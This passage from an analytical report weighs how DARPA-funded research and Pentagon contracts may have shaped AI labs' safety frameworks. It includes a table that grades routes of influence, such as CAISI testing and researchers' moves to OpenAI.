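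Buying power and research influence affect labs differently. If the Pentagon threatens to cancel a contract unless a lab allows its model to select targets, and the lab agrees, the lab has changed its rules without learning anything about making models safe. It could restore the old rule the day after the Pentagon stopped buying. If a DARPA team publishes a new attack and the lab adds it to its tests, it learns something lasting, even if it has never sold anything to the military. The two kinds of influence can also push in opposite directions, since a customer usually wants fewer restrictions and a new attack is a reason for stronger safeguards.

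Contracts could still affect a safety framework. Anthropic's framework requires a designated officer to check that major contracts are consistent with it, and a valuable contract gives the company a reason to interpret the framework leniently. But the limits on what customers may do are in a separate usage policy. The framework's change log covers four revisions between April and July 2026, and none of the listed changes concerns military customers, so there is no sign in the log that the dispute affected the framework.

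### Grades by route

| Route | Grade for DARPA's influence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the frameworks | None for any of the three labs | Evidence that a specific rule uses a DARPA-funded result |
| White House and Seoul commitments | None | Drafting records that trace a commitment to a DARPA programme |
| CAISI's testing agreements | None so far | A DARPA-funded method in CAISI's tests of a lab's model |
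| Accord on outside auditors | Open | Evidence about who shaped it |
| Mądry's and Kolter's moves to OpenAI | Common funding, provisionally | A DARPA-funded attack or method in OpenAI's tests |
| DARPA managers' moves into industry | Open | A former manager who worked on a lab's safety rules |
| RAND and nuclear testing | None; the influence comes from other bodies | DARPA funding for the particular work |
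| Military contracts and the usage dispute | Outside the scale | Nothing, because the scale measures the influence of research |

The grade for OpenAI is provisional because it depends on what Mądry did there. DARPA and OpenAI have both supported Mądry's work, but the grade also requires the work supported by each to be related. Leading the team that tests models for dangerous abilities would meet that condition, since that role and the DARPA-supported work both involve finding out what an adversary could make a system do. If Mądry had worked only on unrelated research at OpenAI, the grade would fall to "contact", unless Kolter's role on the board were enough to keep it.
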